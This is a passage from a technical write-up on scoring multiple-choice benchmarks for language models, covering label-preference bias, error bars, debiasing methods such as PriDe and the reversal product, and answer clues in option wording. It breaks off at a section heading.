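The ranking is the same under every score. Cai and colleagues concluded that one run is enough for a fair comparison, and used single runs for nearly all of their other results. But three sizes of one model are easy to rank, and on MMBench, closely matched models from different developers can change rank. The gaps also depend on the score: on SITE, GPT-5 leads GPT-5 nano by 9 points on one run and by 24 points under hard scoring.

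Cai and colleagues suggest that a large drop from non-circular to soft or hard scores reflects lucky guesses. This explains drops in hard scores but not in soft ones, because guesses succeed just as often on average when the options rotate. Nano's drop of 9.5 points on SITE therefore needs another explanation. The original answer key may happen to suit its label preference, or the drop may come from how soft scoring weights questions. Soft scoring counts each rotation as a separate question, so a question with six options counts three times as much as one with two. If questions with more options are harder, this lowers the score. Averaging over the rotations of each question first, and then over questions, gives every question equal weight.

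All-correct scoring still counts some lucky guesses, as the MMSI figures show. MMSI questions have four options, so GPT-5's soft score of 41.4% corresponds to a k of 21.8%, but its hard score is 26.1%. The hard scores of mini and nano are also about 4 points above their k. When these models don't know the answer, they probably keep choosing the same option because of its text, and sometimes that option is correct.

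Goliakova and colleagues looked for the most informative score of a model's stability that could be obtained with little computation. They ran ten models of under 10 billion parameters on 17 tasks, with the answer options in every possible order. They then used R², which is 1 for a perfect linear relation, to measure how well scores from a few orders predicted the flip rate over all orders and the accuracy in the original order. Over the cyclic shifts, the all-correct score predicted the flip rate better than the average did (R² of 0.92 against 0.88), while the average was the better predictor of the original accuracy (0.99 against 0.96).

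They recommend the all-correct score when both matter, but its advantage is small (0.942 against 0.932 for the two combined). Their other argument, that it distinguishes between models with the same average, is more persuasive. An average of 50% can mean that a model always gets the same half of the questions right, or that it gets each question right half the time. The all-correct score is 50% in the first case and close to zero in the second. They also warn that all-correct scores vary noticeably with the choice of random orders, which is a good reason to use the cyclic shifts or at least to publish the orders.

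### How noise affects the scores

Random variation is about as likely to raise the average as to lower it, but it tends to lower the minimum. Suppose a model guesses evenly among the options and its true accuracy is 25% on all four variants. On a test of 198 questions, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.1 points. The lowest of four independent measurements is on average 1.03 standard errors below the true value, so the expected minimum is about 22%, or 3 points too low.

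The variants contain the same questions, so their scores usually rise and fall together, which reduces the minimum's downward bias. The bias is proportional to the square root of 1 minus the correlation between variants. For a model that knows half the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, the correlation is 0.6 and the bias on 198 questions is about 2.2 points. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, the bias is at most about 0.4 points. It also disappears when one variant scores far below the rest, because that variant is then the lowest every time. Noise therefore lowers the minimum most for models without a label preference, which are the models that scoring by the minimum should favour.

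A tester can avoid most of this bias by randomly splitting the questions in half, using one half to find the variant with the lowest accuracy, and reporting that variant's accuracy on the other half. This makes the standard error larger.

Random errors also lower the all-correct score, however large the test is. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly and its errors are independent, its average is 95% but its all-correct score over four calls is 81%. A model that answers the same 95% of the questions correctly every time scores 95% on both. Because run-to-run variation alone can cause this drop, the tester should also calculate the all-correct score over four calls with the options in the same order.

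### Error bars

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy a, measured in a single run on n independent questions, as √(a(1 − a)/n). The true accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time. This treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool of similar questions, which is right when the aim is to measure knowledge of a subject and not just performance on one list.

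Four versions of 500 questions produce 2,000 answers, but the answers are not independent, because a model that knows the answer to a question tends to get all four versions right. The correct method for calculating the standard error treats all versions of a question as one cluster. When every question has the same number of versions, the tester can average the scores for each question's versions, which gives 500 numbers between 0 and 1, and divide the standard deviation of these numbers by the square root of 500.

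For an even guesser that knows half the answers, the three possible calculations give these results.

| Calculation | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| One version, 500 answers | 2.2 |
| Four versions, treated as one cluster per question | 1.8 |
| Four versions, wrongly treated as 2,000 separate questions | 1.1 |

The extra versions make the average more precise, but by much less than the same number of new questions would. Miller gives the example of MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each translated into ten languages. Its clustered standard error was 1.6 points, compared with 0.9 points from the simple formula. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one.

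Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

The standard error of k is 4/3 that of the average. An all-correct score has only one result per question, right or wrong, so the single-run formula applies. For the minimum, the tester can use a bootstrap, drawing many random samples of questions with replacement and recalculating the score for each. Each draw must take a question with all its versions, as Zhu and colleagues did for their flip rates. The bootstrap shows how much the minimum varies but doesn't correct the minimum's downward bias.

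### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is better. For each question, the tester averages each model's results over the versions and subtracts one average from the other, then calculates the standard error of the mean difference across questions. Questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, and the subtraction removes this shared difficulty. If both models have a standard error of 1.8 points and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points with pairing and 2.5 points without it. Pairing works fully only if both models are given the answer options in the same orders.

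Pairing and averaging over several calls work well together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, but using both methods reduces the standard error of a comparison to 1 or 2 points (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025).

Miller also calculates the smallest difference a test can reliably detect. In his example with 198 questions, making ten calls per question instead of one reduces this from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (With the correlation he assumes, the figures should be 12.9 and 6.8, because he puts one of the variances at 1/9 instead of 1/12.) Even with ten calls per question, a test this small can't reliably separate models 4 points apart, whichever score the tester uses.

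Comparing two models' all-correct scores depends only on the questions that one model passes and the other fails. Suppose the first model alone passes 40 questions and the second alone passes 20. The difference of 20 questions has a standard error of the square root of 60, or 7.7, so it is 2.6 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. This is McNemar's test, which Zhu and colleagues used for their paired comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates clustered and paired error bars from a table of results for each question.

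### Which score to report

The average over a balanced set of versions should be the main score, with k beside it if readers need a figure that excludes guessing. Neither score depends on the language model's favourite label if the know-or-guess model holds, and both have simple error bars. Reports should also include the four placement accuracies.

The all-correct score instead measures how often a user can rely on the answer whatever the order of the options. When reliability matters, testers should report it with the number of orders and the all-correct score over the same number of identical calls. A tester who needs to match earlier results on Nvr-X-MMLU can add the minimum, but should publish all four variant accuracies so that readers can recover k.

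## Correcting a model's answers for label preference

Instead of remapping the labels, a tester can leave the questions unchanged and adjust the probabilities that the model gives to the labels. This produces one final answer per question, whereas remapping may produce several that disagree. But the score then measures the model and the correction together, so someone who uses the model without the correction may get different answers.

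Asking a model to be unbiased doesn't work well. Zheng and colleagues told gpt-3.5-turbo that the options had been randomly shuffled and that it should consider them without bias. Its accuracy then varied slightly more with the label of the correct answer, and the standard deviation across the four labels rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points. The methods that do help adjust the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

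### Averaging over orderings

The most direct correction is to ask the question with its options in several orders and average the probability the model gives each option. In the four cyclic shifts of the Jovian question, hydrogen is labelled A in the first version, D in the second, C in the third and B in the fourth. Its corrected probability is the average of the probabilities the model gave it under those four labels. The option with the highest average becomes the answer.

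If a model ignores the options, each option's probabilities over the four versions add up to p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D, so all four averages are equal and the program has to break a tie. If it always takes the option that came first in the original list, the model scores the share of questions whose published answer is A, which is the problem averaging was meant to solve. If it breaks ties at random, the model scores 25% on average, so correct guesses still count but no longer depend on the published answer's label.

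For a model with some knowledge, averaging often raises accuracy as well. In *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024) averaged over all 24 orders of the options in four-option questions. On CosmosQA, a test of everyday reasoning about short texts, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 72.0%. The accuracy of FlanT5-3B, whose answers depended much less on the order, rose only from 85.7% to 86.1%.

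Zheng and colleagues found that averaging over the four cyclic shifts spreads the probabilities more evenly over the options and sometimes changes answers the model had given with high confidence.

### Dividing out a label prior

Zheng and colleagues designed PriDe (short for "debiasing with prior estimation") to get a similar effect for little more than one call per question. It assumes that the probability of a label is the product of two parts, rescaled so that the four labels add up to 1:

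probability of a label ∝ prior for the label × belief in the option shown there.

The prior is the model's label preference. To estimate it without the answer key, the tester runs all four shifts of a question and averages the logarithm of each label's probability. Logarithms turn the product of the prior and the belief into a sum. Over the four shifts, every option appears once at every label, so the belief part has the same average for A, B, C and D, and any remaining difference between the labels comes from the prior. In practice, the program multiplies the four probabilities of A, takes the fourth root, does the same for the other labels, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

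The tester does this for about 5% of the questions and averages the priors. Each remaining question needs one call, and the program divides the model's probabilities by the average prior. A four-option test then takes an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 calls per question, or about 16,100 calls for MMLU, compared with 56,168 for running all four shifts on every question.

*SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several correct answers, illustrates the division with a model that favours A. The table applies the numbers from that example to the version of the Jovian question with hydrogen at B.

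| Label | Option | Model's probability | Prior | Ratio | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Oxygen | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| B | Hydrogen | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| C | Helium | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| D | Carbon | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.13 |

The model's own answer is oxygen, and the corrected answer is hydrogen. (*SATA-BENCH* prints the third ratio as 1.0, but 0.1 divided by 0.2 is 0.5.)

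Because this prior favours A by two to one, the division can change an answer of A only if A leads by less than two to one. Zheng and colleagues saw this pattern in their 20 models, where PriDe mostly changed answers given with low confidence, usually to the model's second most probable option. A model that has written a long argument for one letter probably gives that letter nearly all the probability, so PriDe would seldom change its answer.

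The estimated priors were stable whether Zheng and colleagues used 2% or 20% of the questions. The priors also transferred reasonably well from one subject area to another, although accuracy fell slightly when the areas were very different, such as humanities and school science. A tester who changes subject should estimate the prior again, which takes little computation.

PriDe's weakness is using one average prior for every question. Liusie and colleagues tried a similar correction, with one fixed weight per label, and measured how far a model's probabilities moved between two orderings, with 0 meaning not at all. For Llama 2 7B on a reading test, the figure fell only from 0.67 to 0.58. A variant that apparently fits the weights to each question lowered it to 0.35. Some of the preference seems to vary by question, and a single average can't remove that part.

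A simpler correction has more serious problems. In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) divided each label's probability by how often the model had chosen that label on about 200 other questions. If D is correct more often than A in those questions, a model with no label preference will choose D more often, and the division will lower D's score relative to A's even though there is no preference to correct. The method also fails when a model never chooses a label. Llama 2 7B never chose D on ARC, a school science test, so the correction would require dividing by zero.

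None of these methods can correct a preference for the text of an option, since the text moves with the option. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) points out that PriDe therefore cannot correct a model's preference for well-known names.

### Multiplying over a reversal

Wei and colleagues also proposed a method that calls the model twice. The tester shows the options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities the model gives each option, and picks the option with the largest product. With this method, GPT-3.5 scored 61.8% on MMLU, about 2.5 points above the average of the two separate runs.

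Ok and colleagues, who call this the reversal product, worked out that it cancels a steady preference for earlier or later labels but leaves a preference for the ends or the middle. The same is true of any test that uses an order and its reverse. A preference for A alone becomes a preference for both ends. Suppose a model knows nothing and gives A a probability of 0.7 and each other label 0.1. The options at the two ends get a product of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and the two in the middle get 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the corrected answer will always be one of the end options.

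Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial preferences to the scores of real models on MMLU. A preference running from front to back did not change the product's answers, but almost all of a preference for the outer labels remained. PriDe largely removed both. On four-option tests, about half of the unevenness in the models' own preferences remains after the reversal, on average.

### Closed models

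PriDe and the reversal product need token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. The table also includes two methods that need only the written answer.

| Method | Calls per four-option question | Needs token probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over cyclic shifts | 4 | Yes, or many sampled answers |
| PriDe | About 1.15 | Yes, or many sampled answers |
| Reversal product | 2 | Yes |
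| Majority vote over cyclic shifts | 4 | No |
| Second call when the model picks its favourite label | 1 or 2 | No |

Zheng and colleagues worked around the restriction for gpt-3.5-turbo by sampling 100 answers to each prompt and counting the letters. This raises the number of calls PriDe needs to 115 per question, and a probability near 0.5 still has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If a letter never appears in the samples, its estimated probability is zero, and so is its estimated prior for that question. The tester therefore has to add a small amount to every count.

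Averaging is easier to adapt. Liusie and colleagues suggest putting the options in a new random order for each sampled answer and counting how often the model picks each option. A majority vote over the four shifts takes even less computation, but a model that always answers A gives each option one vote, so the tester again needs a fair way to break ties.

In their text-only method, Wei and colleagues ask the model once and accept its answer unless it is the label the model chooses most often overall. In that case they ask again with the options reversed and use the second answer. Results were mixed. For Google's PaLM 2, accuracy rose by 0.6 points on MMLU but fell by 5.8 on WinoGrande, a test with two options, and they found no clear reason for the losses on that test. One flaw is that the method can turn a preference for the first option into a preference for the last. If a model always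 answers A, the method rejects its first answer, reverses the options, and accepts A again, which now stands for the option that was originally last.

### Counterfactual prompting

Moore and colleagues tried to avoid label preference by changing what the tester measures. First-token reading compares the probabilities of four different tokens, and a model may give one of them a higher probability whatever the question is. Counterfactual prompting instead puts each label into its own prompt and compares the probability of the same word after each prompt. The four prompts end in "answer choice A is the", "answer choice B is the" and so on, and the tester takes the label after which "best" is most probable. This method also requires token probabilities.

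The method failed. With counterfactual prompts, SOLAR scored 36.6% on ordinary MMLU and only 11.3% on Nvr-A, the excluded-label variant where it scored lowest. With first-token reading, it had scored 56.4% and 50.3% respectively. The next table gives k and the placement spread, calculated from the published variant accuracies as in the earlier sections. All figures are in percent or percentage points.

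| Model | k, first token | k, counterfactual | Spread, first token | Spread, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 98.7 | 57.6 |
| LLaMA 2 | 15.8 | 0.6 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| LLaMA 3 | 44.9 | 16.9 | 20.7 | 40.8 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 2.3 | 71.7 | 70.2 |
| SOLAR | 44.3 | 4.6 | 36.6 | 75.3 |

The spread doubled for SOLAR and LLaMA 3 and shrank substantially only for GPT-2, which had no knowledge to measure. The larger problem is that k fell sharply. Four of these models could answer a fair share of the questions when they had to name a letter, but comparing the probability of "best" failed to detect most of that knowledge. Using the same word for every option removes differences in how readily a model predicts each letter, but a model can still assign "best" a higher probability after "choice A is the" than after "choice D is the".

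The gap between 36.6% and 11.3% overstates the effect of labels on SOLAR. Its ordinary score is higher than all four of its variant scores, which average 28.5%. MMLU's answer key is close to balanced, so a label preference alone should have put the ordinary score near that average. Mistral's ordinary score is also well above its variant average, at 33.8% compared with 26.7%. Something else must have differed between the ordinary and remapped runs, perhaps the original order of the options.

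Mistral's results also show why a tester should not judge a correction by correlation alone. With counterfactual prompts, its accuracy on ordinary MMLU no longer correlated with its label preference on the empty prompt, yet it scored only 10.7% on Nvr-A.

### Reasoning first

In a follow-up, Moore and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B would do better if it reasoned before answering the counterfactual question. They compared three procedures that all ended by asking "do you believe choice A is most correct?" for each label and measuring the probability of "Yes".

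With no reasoning, the model's label preference on an empty prompt explained 68% of the variance in how often it chose each label. When the model first wrote up to 100 tokens of step-by-step reasoning, the figure rose to 93%. In the third procedure, APriCoT (agnostically primed chain of thought), the model evaluates choice A step by step and marks it correct or incorrect, then does the same for B, C and D in separate prompts. Repeating this ten times produces 40 pieces of reasoning per question. With APriCoT, the explained variance fell to 35%, and the model chose the four labels about as often as each was correct.

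| Procedure | Variance explained by label preference | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual prompts only | 68% | 38.0% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 93% | 35.6% |
| APriCoT | 35% | 42.8% |

Moore and colleagues compare the rise to 93% with confirmation bias, in which the model settles on a choice early and then reasons towards it. APriCoT would prevent this by making the model consider every option. *More Bias, Less Bias* (2025) reports that a related prompting method also made answers less sensitive to the order of the options.

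The percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. The correlations behind them are negative, so the model tended to avoid the labels it had favoured on the empty prompt. Moore and colleagues have no explanation for this. They calculated a correlation over the four labels in each of 57 subjects, but used the same four preference values every time, so the evidence is closer to four data points than to 228. The answer key, which has no label preference, still gave 8%. APriCoT's 42.8% is also far below the 57.4% that the earlier LLaMA 3 scored on MMLU with plain first-token reading, so APriCoT is a poor way to measure what a model knows.

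The result also seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that step-by-step reasoning reduced the placement spread in most of their eight models. The studies used models of different sizes, but reasoning also reduced the spread in Li and colleagues' two smallest models.

How each study read the model's answer is a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues let each model reason and then write its letter. Moore and colleagues cut the reasoning off after 100 tokens, presumably often before the model reached a conclusion, and then compared probabilities of "Yes". Hanna and Feng also tested Llama 3.1 8B, and its accuracy on MMLU questions became much more even across the four labels when it reasoned. The 93% is therefore a reason for caution about truncated reasoning and counterfactual questions, but it is weak evidence about models that finish their reasoning and name an answer.

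Reasoning doesn't guarantee stable scores, though. Zheng and colleagues found that it only reduced gpt-3.5-turbo's standard deviation across labels from 5.5 to 4.5 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that moving the correct answers and reordering the options in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, mostly changed reasoning models' scores by more than 5 points. But the test has only 198 questions, so chance could account for part of these changes.

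### How often answers change, and where they go

To compare corrections, a tester needs to know what each one changes. A common measure of label preference is the unevenness of the chosen letters, meaning the standard deviation of the four letters' shares among all the model's answers. In October 2026, Ok and colleagues proved that over a balanced set of orderings, this unevenness is exactly the product of two quantities:

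unevenness = flip rate × skew.

The skew is the same standard deviation, calculated only for the questions whose chosen option changes when the options move.

The proof is short. If a model picks hydrogen in all four shifts, its answers are A, D, C and B, one of each letter. Every question with a stable answer therefore contributes equally to the four letters, whether the answer is right or wrong. Let F be the flip rate and g the share of a letter among the answers to the remaining questions. That letter's share among all answers is then

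f = (1 − F) × 1/4 + F × g.

Subtracting 1/4 from both sides gives f − 1/4 = F × (g − 1/4). Each letter's distance from an even share is F times its distance among the changing answers, so the standard deviation is also F times as large. The argument works for any number of options and doesn't depend on the know-or-guess model.

Two very different models can therefore have the same overall letter frequencies. Suppose one model changes its answer on 40% of the questions and chooses A in 40% of those answers, with 20% for each other letter. Another changes its answer on 10% of the questions but chooses A in 85% of those answers, with 5% for each other letter. Both choose A 31% of the time overall and every other letter 23% of the time. The first model's answers need to be more stable, while the second model has a strong preference for A that affects few of its answers.

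The placement spread splits in the same way. It equals the flip rate times the spread in accuracy among the questions whose answers change.

The formula fails for unbalanced sets. If a tester uses only an order and its reversal, a model that always picks hydrogen might answer only A and D, so its answers will be spread unevenly across the letters even though it has no label preference. Ok and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the unevenness that the stable answers contribute.

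### What the corrections achieved

Ok and colleagues studied 41 open models on 12 benchmarks with first-token reading. They compared the corrections on the ten benchmarks with more than two options, because reversing two options is the same as shifting them. They estimated PriDe's prior on 5% of the questions and scored every method on the rest. The table shows averages, with changes in percentage points relative to no correction. "Consistently wrong" means the model picked the same wrong option in every shift.

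| Correction | Placement spread (points) | Change in flip rate | Model pairs that change rank (%) | Change in accuracy | Change in consistently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | – | 15.4 | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | −0.8 | 15.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | −15.0 | 10.6 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | −15.7 | 10.6 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe and the reversal product reduced the spread by similar amounts, but in different ways. PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged, as answers stopped changing on 3.5% of the questions and started changing on 2.7%, but the changing answers became less concentrated on one letter. If PriDe's assumptions held exactly, dividing out the prior would have made each question's answers agree. This mostly didn't happen, which fits the evidence that preferences vary between questions, although Ok and colleagues could not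 distinguish such variation from errors in the estimated prior.

The reversal product made many more answers stable. It also made rankings more reliable, cutting the share of model pairs that changed places between orderings from 15.4% to 10.6%, while PriDe had no effect on that share. Using both methods narrowed the spread more than either did alone, but didn't improve the rankings more than the reversal product did. The spread was slightly smaller still, at 4.6 points, when Ok and colleagues replaced PriDe's prior with each letter's average probability.

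About two in five of the questions that the reversal product settled ended on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that option more often than any other across the orderings. In 38% of them, the model had moved only between wrong options across all the shifts, so it lost no correct answers there. The rise of 6.2 points in consistently wrong answers therefore mostly reflects preferences the model already had. Still, a lower flip rate reported without accuracy can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is.

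### When to correct

Testers usually don't need to correct a model's answers to estimate how much it knows. Averaging accuracy over the four shifts already cancels label preference, and k can be calculated from that average. Correcting the answers first combines evidence from several calls, which raises accuracy (by 2.8 points for the reversal product) and makes the score hard to compare with published results from single runs.

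Correction is useful when someone needs one answer to each question, such as when a model labels data or a report lists the questions a model can answer. With four calls per question, the simplest choice is to average over the cyclic shifts, or to take a majority vote if the model is closed. With two calls, dividing out a prior and then taking the reversal product narrowed the placement spread most in the tests by Ok and colleagues. With one call, PriDe at least reduces the effect of a favourite letter. If a model's answers change almost as often when the same prompt is repeated as when the options are reordered, as Ok and colleagues found for closed OpenAI models, there is little preference to correct.

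The uncorrected results, along with the placement accuracies and the flip rate, are what matter to people who will use the model without a correction. A tester who publishes corrected scores should apply the same method to every model and print the uncorrected scores beside the corrected ones.

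## What relabelling leaves in place: clues in the wording of the options

A model that always chooses the longest option is using a content clue, a feature of the option texts that hints at the right answer without the knowledge the test should measure. Remapping can't expose this strategy because it doesn't change which option is longest. The model picks the same option in every ordering, so it gets each question right in all versions or wrong in all of them, and its average, minimum-over-variants and all-correct scores are equal. The same is true of any rule that depends only on the option texts and doesn't break ties by position.

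Suppose the longest option is correct in 40% of the questions on a four-option test. The table compares a model that has no relevant knowledge and always picks the longest option with one that answers 20% of the questions from knowledge and guesses evenly among the labels on the rest.

| Result | Always the longest option | Knows 20%, guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 40% | 40% |
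| Minimum over the excluded-label variants | 40% | 40% |
| All correct, four shifts | 40% | 20.3% |
| k calculated from the average | 20% | 20% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 78.8% |

The first model has no knowledge, but its calculated k is 20%, and even its all-correct score is 40%. If a model knows 30% of the answers and chooses the longest option on the rest with the same success rate, all three scores are 58% and the calculated k is 44%.

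An all-correct score well above k shows that a model makes steady choices even where it is wrong, but it doesn't show why. A model that knows 40% of the answers and has firm false beliefs about the rest would produce the same results as the model that always picks the longest option. The tester has to change the wording or remove the question to tell the two models apart.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used the all-correct rule when they tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Google models. To be as sure as possible that a model had the knowledge, they used only questions it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. For gemma-2b-it, that left 172 of the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The rule excludes questions a model gets right only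 because of the letter on the correct option, but it keeps every question where a steady preference for some wording happens to lead to the correct answer.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models trained without material on dangerous biology. It removed the WMDP-Bio questions that models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions, about two thirds of the test. Models scored much higher on the removed questions than on the others, so the full test can overstate a model's dangerous knowledge.

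### Answering without the question

Researchers had long trained classifiers on incomplete test items to look for clues of this kind. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, were the first to show that language models can find them from a prompt with a few solved examples. They gave four open models only the options from three benchmarks: MMLU, the school science test ARC, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short text. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly did better than it would have by always giving the letter that was most often correct.

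Llama 2 70B made the largest gain, 33 points on HellaSwag. People wrote the correct endings in that benchmark and models wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answers. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they judged each option separately, which suggests that they compare the options.

A prompted model may miss clues that a trained one finds. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option without seeing any question, and tested it on items not used in training. The last column of the table corrects its accuracy for guessing, which gives roughly the k that this classifier would get from a balanced set of orderings.

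| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy from options alone (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 39 | 19 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag (a corrected part of HellaSwag) | 4 | 93 | 91 |

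Clues are hard to remove once they are in a test. GoldenSwag is a selection of HellaSwag questions that models found harder to answer from the options alone when prompted, but the trained classifier did even better on those questions than on the full benchmark. The earlier version of TruthfulQA let models find the answer by picking the odd one out. TruthfulQA v2 therefore has only one wrong option per question, but the classifier still got 83% right.

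These results show that the clues exist, but not that a particular model uses them. Without the extra training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on the MMLU-Pro options.

### How much models gain from seeing the options

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models benefit from the options when they also see the question. They tested 27 models in five formats on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and several sets of mathematics problems. Eleven were reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before they answer.

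| Format | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Options only | Reasons about the options, then chooses one |
| Question with options | Reasons with both in view, then chooses |
| Question only | Reasons, then gives its answer in free text |
| Question first, options later | Reasons about the question, then sees the options and names a letter at once |
| "No other option is correct" | Answers with this text in place of one of the options, sometimes the correct one |

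Their measure of exploitation compares accuracy with options, A_MC, and accuracy in free text, A_FT. With n for the number of options (the study calls it k), it is

E = (A_MC − 1/n) − A_FT × (n − 1)/n.

Rearranging the terms shows what E measures:

E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/n].

The expression in square brackets is the know-or-guess formula with free-text accuracy in place of k. E is therefore the part of the multiple-choice score not explained by free-text ability or by guessing evenly among the options. If a model gets 60% in free text and 90% with four options, guessing should bring it to 70%, so E is 20 points.

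Nearly every model had a positive E, and reasoning models generally had a higher one. According to Raman and colleagues, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options than without. OpenAI's o3 must be an exception, because it already scored 77.3% with free-text answers. Its E on four-option questions could not exceed 17 points, however much it used the options, so E is a poor way to compare strong models with weak ones.

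A reasoning model was sometimes right with options and wrong without them. One innocent explanation, that the model worked out a slightly wrong answer and then picked the nearest option, accounted for only about 23% of these cases. The grading may also have contributed. A program compared the free-text answers with the key and probably marked correct answers in an unexpected form as wrong, which would raise E.

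The options-only format avoids the grading problem. Qwen3 32B scored 13 points above chance on it, and every reasoning model did better than every model without reasoning training. Some of the models without it scored below chance, mostly on benchmarks that originally had no options. The wrong options in those benchmarks came from other models' mistakes, so they may have looked more plausible than the right ones.

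Models lost much of the advantage when they reasoned about the question before seeing the options. Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores remain a good guide to free-text ability if models do all their reasoning beforehand. The ICML 2026 summary of the work, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, also warns that the wrong option a model chooses often misrepresents the mistake it made.

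### Harder wrong options

MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder version of MMLU, with ten options instead of four. Raman and colleagues tested models on both using only the answer options, without the questions, and corrected the scores for the different chance levels. Most models scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but two Mistral models scored higher, and reasoning models did better on MMLU-Pro than the other models did on MMLU. Harder options therefore do not reliably stop models from using clues in the options.

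The trained classifier picks up more from the wording of the options, with a corrected accuracy of 34% on MMLU-Pro and 19% on MMLU. GPT-4 Turbo wrote MMLU-Pro's additional wrong options, and a classifier can learn to recognise their style even if most prompted models don't.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) found that near-perfect scores often fell when each question had 100 options, mainly because there were more wrong answers to confuse with the right one. But models that were unsure also fell back on choosing by position, so such a test needs remapping even more than one with fewer options.

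### What the written reasoning shows

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, examined how models choose when they have only the options. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All the models scored well above chance without the question, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on ARC.

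Balepur, Desai and Rudinger mostly compared each model with itself, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning before answering significantly raised options-only accuracy in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and longer reasoning added little. Reasoning models had a clear lead in the study by Raman and colleagues, but that study compared different models. The lead may therefore come from how developers train reasoning models rather than from the text the models write before answering.

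One of the researchers then sorted 180 examples of the models' reasoning from ARC answer options alone by strategy. Some relied on trivial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. More often the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out options that were false in themselves, noticed what several options had in common, or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if it chose the correct answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%.

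Trivial cues were associated with wrong answers on ARC, although not on MMLU. A model that answers correctly without seeing the question is therefore not always using a shallow trick. If it reconstructs the question and answers it, it uses some of the knowledge being tested, unless it remembers the item from training. The researchers could not rule out such memorisation.

The reliability of this evidence depends on whether the written reasoning reflects how the model chose. In one of several checks, GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time. In another, the researchers tampered with the options in 42 questions, for instance by printing the right answer twice, and the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. These checks show that the reasoning fits the answer and responds to the options. However, a model that chose by some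 other cue and then made up a justification could still pass the first check, so the shares of the different strategies are rough.

Another experiment tests whether models ignore the question when they are given it. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, searched six commonsense benchmarks for pairs of questions that could share the same two options but had different answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "the rain", and each is correct for one of the questions. A rule that uses only the options picks the same one both times, so it is right once per pair and scores 50%. Pairing the questions this way removes the advantage of relying on clues in the options' content, just as a balanced answer key removes the advantage of favouring one label.

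The search produced 820 questions. Twelve open models ranked almost the same on them as on the original benchmarks, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings. So none of these models ranked where it did mainly because of clues in the options. But clues that help every model by a similar amount would inflate all the scores without changing the ranking. The models also predate the current reasoning models.

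### The length of the options

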